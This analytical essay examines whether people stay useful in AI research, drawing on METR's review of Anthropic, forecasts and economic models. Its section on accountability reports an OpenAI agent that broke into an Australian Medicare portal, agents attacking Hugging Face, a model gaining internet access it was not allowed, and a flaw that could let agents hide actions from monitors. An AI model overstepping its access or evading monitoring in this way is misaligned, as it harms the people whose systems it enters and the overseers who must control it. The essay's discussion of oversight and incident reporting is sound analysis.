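METR was right about the wording. Reasonable changes of method move METR's own estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can reliably tell 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would have assumed a clearer margin than Anthropic had.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

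The company's public estimates rose within a few months. According to Mowshowitz, the September technical report on Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but still did not claim a doubling. The report on Haiku 5.5 then put it at 1.7 times, and METR's November assessment put it at about two. New data explain some of the rise, but outsiders would have seen it sooner if Anthropic had published results for models it was already using internally.

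In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the published evidence inadequate. The staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which is close to what METR found at the company six months later.

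Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on dangerous capabilities, replied on the day METR published. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" analyzing Anthropic's pace and where it stands against its policy.

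### What a doubled pace says about people

A doubled pace measures how much Anthropic's researchers gain from better AI, but not how much the researchers themselves contribute. METR's trials with software developers had the same limitation. The pace could have doubled even if the researchers had become unnecessary but kept approving everything.

METR's finding on autonomy comes closer to answering the question. If AI can't make the most important contributions alone, Anthropic's models would improve more slowly without its researchers. The finding is therefore fairly good evidence that people still improve the result at one of the places where AI does most of the work. It applies to October 2026 and is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

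The faster pace could also end the collaboration sooner. If people stop adding anything once models reach a certain level of ability, and reaching it would have taken six years at Anthropic's old pace, it would take three at twice the pace. Freestyle chess players could win tournaments for years without doing much to improve the next engine, whereas Anthropic's researchers use each model to build its successor.

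That conclusion holds only if the doubling applies to the abilities people still contribute. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, while people mostly contribute judgement about which tasks to attempt. If models' judgement is improving at its old rate, the six years would still take six years, and by then Anthropic's researchers would be directing far more capable agents. METR says it is uncertain how far the acceleration carries over to broader, less clearly specified work.

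## Who answers for what agents do

Anthropic's researchers may keep directing its models only until the models' judgement catches up with theirs. Someone would still have to answer for what the models do after that, but whether this would give people useful work depends on what answering for an agent involves. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the incident is a good test because the company had to answer for it in public.

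### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

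Nobody noticed the break-in at the time. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This led OpenAI to review old training and evaluation runs, and it found the break-in in August. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of it from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
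| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

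For the first 54 days, nobody was watching closely enough. For the other 38, people knew but were slow to tell those who needed to know, and OpenAI accounts for 29 of those days. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later gave two reasons for the second. The company wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff also saw the break-in as a technical matter and so wrote to technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The coordination argument emphasises how slowly people read and pass on information, but people at OpenAI mostly hesitated or wrote to the wrong recipient.

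### The hearing in Sydney

Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had already published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and promised a task force and help with the country's cyber defences.

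The company has faced few legal consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor and didn't directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law.

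OpenAI also had little to lose by staying silent. Kwon agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't sent its email. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged they could choose whether to tell the government. Outsiders can't hold a company accountable for an incident they don't know about, so accountability for agents depends heavily on a duty to report.

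Kwon answered for the agent as an executive of OpenAI, which had built and run it, and the inquiry could question him about what the company had since changed. He could do so whether or not anyone had supervised the agent. This already differs from the idea that a programmer stays at the keyboard because somebody has to take responsibility.

### Pauses and automatic monitors

OpenAI did become more cautious. In August it paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In September the company stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

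OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the model had failed the company's safety evaluations. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

People can still manage this kind of supervision because these decisions are few and each covers a great many agents. But agents did much of the work that informed the decision to resume. Teams of them tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. The pause also hardly slowed the move towards more agents, according to OpenAI's own figures for October.

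Monitoring has also become more automatic. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single example chosen by the company.

People couldn't do this monitoring by reading. OpenAI's review covers billions of old runs, and a person spending one minute on each would need more than 8,000 working years to get through the first billion. OpenAI is instead spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models that help search the records. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

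People still have to decide what to do about each alarm, and the amount of work depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose it checks a billion runs and a person needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm.

| Runs flagged by mistake | False alarms | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 83 working years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | about 10 working months |

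A monitor that rarely raises false alarms could therefore let a small team oversee a vast number of agents. But a monitor can also raise few false alarms by flagging fewer runs, and so miss more real incidents. Those incidents go unnoticed unless someone checks the runs it didn't flag.

Outsiders have started to test the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI's own conclusion was more reassuring, as it had found no way for agents to reach the internet easily while hiding their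 activity from its monitors. The outside review is good evidence that a company shouldn't be the only one checking its monitors, and that checking them is useful work for people.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants such outsiders to work inside AI companies permanently. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to host evaluators from other organisations, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Both commitments are voluntary. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which began before the essay appeared, suggest that the value of embedded evaluators will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish.

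OpenAI has also proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Someone would then have to decide whether to start a run, not just whether to stop it after something has gone wrong. Agents could draft the argument and look for flaws in it, so the requirement would keep people involved only if a person with the authority to refuse the run read the argument closely.

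### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, obliges companies that sell high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, along with some safety components of products such as machinery.

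Writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts most research and testing of AI before a product reaches the market, which covers much of what agents do inside AI laboratories. A company that uses agents to build a hiring system would have to let people oversee the finished system, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read its code. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

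One part of Article 14 does require people to check individual results. When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The EU could have written a similar rule for important code, but the Act doesn't include one.

American measures focus on companies. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary. Auditors could criticise a company for reviewing too little of its agents' code, but that is different from a rule that a person must review it.

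Australia plans to go further, partly because of the Medicare case. The government ordered a rapid review, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, asked whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, citing The Guardian, lists six duties for AI companies that it will consider:

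- keep safety controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents quickly
- allow independent evaluation of models
- publish safety frameworks
- respond when standards and rules change

A new regulator would enforce the duties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. HeadTopics reports that companies that report in time would probably get some protection from penalties, an incentive OpenAI didn't have in August.

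The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that behaved harmfully and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable, and they might expect a person to approve risky actions, at least at first. But if automatic monitors turned out to catch more than people do, a company that relied on tired reviewers could be accused of not taking reasonable steps.

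None of these laws and proposals appears to require a person to review code or research in general. They mostly require a company to control its systems, tell others when something goes wrong and let outsiders inspect them.

### Blame without control

People who argue that accountability will keep humans in software development usually treat two claims as one. The first, that somebody must answer for what agents do, is hard to dispute. The second is that this person must check the agents' work. The Medicare case suggests otherwise, and firms have long answered for work their executives never saw.

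Customers can hold a firm to account in the same way. The consultancy Deloitte agreed to partially refund the Australian government for a $440,000 report that contained several errors, and admitted using generative AI to help produce it (Willison, 2025). The refund gave Deloitte a reason to check its next report more carefully, but did not determine whether a consultant or another AI system should do the checking.

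Requiring a person to sign off on everything can make matters worse. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure even if they had little control over it, which protects the system and the companies behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and pilots who normally supervised it had to fly the plane themselves in a confusing situation. Much of the blame fell on them.

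Software developers could easily end up in this position. A manager might double the target for merged pull requests but still require a named developer to approve each one. The developer would have a few minutes for each change and would approve most of them unread. If one of those changes later exposed customers' data, the record would show who approved it but not how little time they had. The approval rule would help the company assign blame but do almost nothing to improve the software.

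OpenAI's case went better in this respect, because the inquiry questioned the company rather than looking for an engineer to blame. The company could change its monitoring, which no individual approving an agent's steps could have done. The proposed Australian offence is also aimed at companies. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, tells organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks of their own use of AI. That is sensible if the executive can stop an agent or pay for better checks, but an executive who can do neither is in much the same position as the developer.

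### Who might pay for human checks

Accountability could still lead to real human checks if the people who bear the losses insist on them. Customers might do so. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls human oversight essential when organisations use AI for cybersecurity, and Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence* reports that the agency advises buyers to assess vendors on that oversight. But a vendor could satisfy such a buyer with a dashboard and a stop button, so the advice will produce real checks only if buyers ask who looks at what, and for how long.

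Insurers have a stronger reason to care whether a check works, because they pay when it fails. They have long experience with claims over software that people wrote and reviewed, but very little with software that only agents have reviewed, so they might reasonably charge more to cover agent-reviewed software or refuse to cover it. They would also learn from each year's claims. The discount for human review would last if human-reviewed software kept causing smaller losses; otherwise, a competitor could win customers by dropping the requirement. Insurers would be comparing agents with and without people, which is the test of a stable collaboration, although firms that pay for human review may also have smaller losses because they are more careful in other ways.

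A simple calculation indicates where human checks would survive. Let p be the chance that a change contains a serious fault the AI reviewers missed, d the chance that a person would find it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the person's time. The check is worth paying for if

p × d × L > c

Suppose checking a change takes half an hour and costs $50, one change in 10,000 contains such a fault, and the reviewer would find half of these faults. The check pays for itself if the fault would cost more than $1 million. A fault in a payment system could well cost that much, but one in an internal dashboard rarely would. If overloaded reviewers find only one fault in 20, the fault would have to cost more than $10 million for the check to pay for itself.

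New penalties would raise L for the company, so Australia's plans could make human review worthwhile for more kinds of software. This is probably the best version of the accountability argument, because it explains how liability could keep people doing useful work without a law that requires it. The argument still depends on verification, because better AI reviewers would lower p, and if people stopped finding faults that the AI reviewers had missed, d would be zero and no penalty would make human review worth paying for. If a regulator required a signature anyway, the person who signed would have to take the blame for faults they had no realistic chance of finding.

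## Models and forecasts of research without people

Economists who study automation ask whether people's contribution becomes more valuable or easier to do without as machines do more of the work. Whether a human check is worth paying for is one case of this question.

Their usual formula for combining the two is

Y = (aH^r + (1 − a)M^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, H is human input, M is machine input, and a is the weight on human input. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At s = 1 the formula becomes Y = H^a × M^(1 − a). The table gives output when the weights are equal (a = 0.5).

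| Human input | Machine input | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 250 |

Suppose human and machine input have equal weight in production, with a constant elasticity of substitution s, and human input is fixed at 1. If s = 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much the machines do, as in Amdahl's law when half the work stays human. If s = 2, the person raises output by 73% when machine input is 10, but by only 6% when it is 1,000. In this model, collaboration is stable if s is 1 or less, because nothing gets done without a person, and transitional if s is greater than 1.

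The formula treats s as fixed, but s can change. Someone who picks good experiments is hard to replace today but may become easy to replace once a model learns to pick them. An estimate of s from existing tools is therefore weak evidence about its value for later ones.

### How replaceable are researchers?

Demirer and colleagues' estimate for ordinary software is 0.25, far below 1, but it measures how easily extra code replaces later effort, such as review, not how easily AI replaces people.

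There is even less evidence for AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) review it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier used differences in relative prices to estimate how easily research labour replaces the computing power used for experiments, but the result was inconclusive.

Whether labour can replace experiments is a different question from whether AI can replace people, since the labour could come from people or AI. If labour can't easily replace experiments, extra agents would soon be waiting for chips, and the shortage of computing power would slow research even if agents had made every human researcher unnecessary.

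Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. I doubt managers could answer precisely enough, because with equal weights, doubling one input raises output by 33% if s = 0.5 and by 46% if s = 2. A tenfold change would make the two cases easy to tell apart, so laboratories might learn more from teams whose use of agents has recently grown that much.

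### When AI research speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues also ask when progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an AI model to a given level takes half as much computing power.

Two feedback loops affect how fast efficiency improves. Past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder, and in most industries they make them harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if the help from better models outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

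The rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so after a 15% rise in efficiency, maintaining the same rate of progress takes about 15% more research effort. A 15% rise in efficiency also raises a model's score by roughly one point. Progress therefore accelerates by itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research more than about 15% more productive.

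Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per point to be rising.

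The condition for runaway acceleration holds the number of researchers fixed, not at zero, so progress could accelerate by itself while people were still essential. AI could also take over all the research without runaway acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but that doesn't follow under this model.

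Acceleration could also come in spurts. Suppose training needs two processes that use equal resources, and AI cuts the resources needed for one of them a hundredfold. The total falls by only about half, and further progress depends almost entirely on the other process. AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new architectures. People could therefore become unnecessary for much of the work while still setting the pace of the rest.

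### Does METR's November finding change the calculation?

In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Four months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

The calculation can be updated with newer claims from Anthropic's staff. The index rises 6.5 points when efficiency rises 2.7-fold, so over 16 points the threshold is a total productivity gain of e^(16/6.5), or about 12 times. By October, staff were claiming a 12-fold gain, but they were using stronger models than Opus 4.8. The gain was therefore spread over more than 16 points, and the average gain per point was still below the threshold.

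The most recent gains come closer to the threshold. The claimed gain had doubled from 6 to 12 times in a few months, which would be enough if the models had improved by 4.5 points or less. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, that improvement would take about four months. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, they would have gained about nine points in four months, and the loop would be about half as strong as needed. Because the claims come from informal polls, the calculation shows only that the loop may be approaching the threshold.

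METR's doubling is not direct evidence of self-sustaining acceleration either, because Anthropic's research inputs were growing too. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but spending on staff, experiments and running agents could still have contributed. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. According to the Noahpinion blog's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

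If Anthropic resembles the rest of the industry, its training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and its efficiency about threefold. If compute kept growing at that rate, doubling the overall pace would require efficiency to improve about 40-fold in a year. METR's finding therefore implies that either algorithms improved enormously or some of the measured gain came from something narrower, such as training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

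*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's finding makes it more likely that the feedback loop is strengthening, but outsiders can't tell whether the loop has passed 15% because they don't know how fast Anthropic's research effort grew.

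### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

A loop that yields 9% per point would need to be about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold. In September, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would need to be five to ten times stronger.

Much of this gap could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a total productivity gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, instead of the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Naam's figure is therefore reasonable if one distrusts the Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity.

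Naam also argued that agents finish only short research tasks reliably, that AI research has diminishing returns, that further acceleration needs exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress hadn't accelerated. METR's assessment weakens the last argument most. In November Naam replied that much of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up with the frontier. METR's lower estimate, which includes other developers' models, is consistent with that.

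Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence. If he is right, AI could still come to do research without people, and progress would then be fast by ordinary standards but not explosive.

### What forecasters expect

| Forecast | Made | Expectation | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario | April 2025 | AI passes human level in mid-2027, superintelligence by early 2028 | Better coding agents are enough to start the acceleration |
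| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence by 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), at the median | People stay ahead in some desk jobs for about 20 years |
| OpenAI's target | Restated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | People set research priorities until then |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Revised October 2026 | AI that can build its successor, most likely in 2027 | AI learns which experiments are worth running |
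| Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours | November 2026 | Near full automation at Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Leading a task soon becomes doing it alone |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI matches the best human judgement, and nobody deliberately slows down |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027 (summarised in *Introducing AI 2027*), now distinguishes an automated coder, which can do all of a laboratory's coding, from a superhuman AI researcher, which also has judgement comparable to the best human researcher's. All six of its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) quotes one of them, Eli Lifland, as saying that his median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030.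 Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The forecasters say METR's assessment influenced them more than any other single source. Their revision therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence for METR's conclusion, and if METR overestimated the acceleration, the forecasters' dates are probably too early.

Clark moved his forecast to 2027 before METR published. In May he had given a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. According to The Random Archivist's *2027* (2026), one of his reasons for the change was TasteVal, a benchmark of experimental judgement. Models' performance had recently been doubling about every three months when measured by experimental compute, but every 14.6 months when measured by the quality they reached on a fixed budget. That is a 16-fold improvement in a year on the first measure and 1.8-fold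 on the second. If coding is close to automated and judgement is what people still add, the choice of measure could move the forecast by years.

Todd's forecast extrapolates from Anthropic's index of the share of research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Very different curves fit these two points. A straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027.

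Both curves predict only how much research Claude will lead under human supervision. Naam points out that Anthropic's graph contains no research tasks that AI completed autonomously. A trend that has stayed at zero gives no basis for predicting when it will rise, so the forecast of full automation by the end of 2027 is a guess about what happens beyond the highest level observed on the index.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates, which apply only if artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. It defines that as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Many people could lose their role in AI research long before AI meets that standard. But the definition is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's standard for white-collar work, so the gap of about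 two decades between the two groups' forecasts is a real disagreement. The panel answered before the autumn's evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A shortage of data could delay progress even after AI takes over AI research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says AI will probably need new methods before it can learn from few examples, which it would have to do in work that programs can't check. People might therefore remain useful as a source of data long after they stop directing research.

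Politics could also delay research without people, though a delay wouldn't make people any better at research. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, yet OpenAI paused some of its training twice in two months. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Measures that would show people becoming unnecessary

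Better measurements could settle some of this before the forecast dates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its oversight, six of which are most relevant to whether people still contribute.

| Metric | Possible sign that people are becoming unnecessary | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only teams compared with human-AI teams | AI alone does as well | The tasks left out judgement |
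| Defects in AI work, by how closely people oversaw it | Close oversight doesn't reduce defects | People oversaw the riskiest work most closely |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time spent on oversight | The company is neglecting it |
| Number of researchers | Fewer researchers | Budget cuts |
| Compute's share of research spending | A rising share | Larger training runs |
| What AI may do without approval | A longer list | Pressure to move faster |

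The comparison of teams is the best of these because it tests whether the collaboration is stable. Chan and colleagues warn that the result depends on the people's expertise and on the rules for working together. They also suggest saving money by adding an AI-only test where results for human experts already exist, but that would leave out the human-AI team, the group that matters most here.

The spending metric is useful because the substitution formula also predicts how spending should divide between people and machines. With equal weights and ten units of machine input, people's share of the value produced rises to 91% if s = 0.5 and falls to 24% if s = 2. If people were the bottleneck, their share of spending should therefore rise as agents became abundant. Total computing costs obscure this change because they include training runs. Another of the 14 metrics, which breaks down computing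 power by use, would let a company compare what it pays researchers with what it spends on running agents.

Chan and colleagues also worry about an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More capable agents could narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes, or widen it by producing more work than people can understand. Measuring the time people spend on oversight isn't enough to tell which is happening. If that time falls and defects stay rare, the dropped checks were probably no longer needed. If defects become more common or more serious, the company has reduced human oversight too soon.

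Companies could report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. That would avoid heavy redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic. But totals could hide a single company that no longer needed its researchers, so officials would have to check each company's figures.
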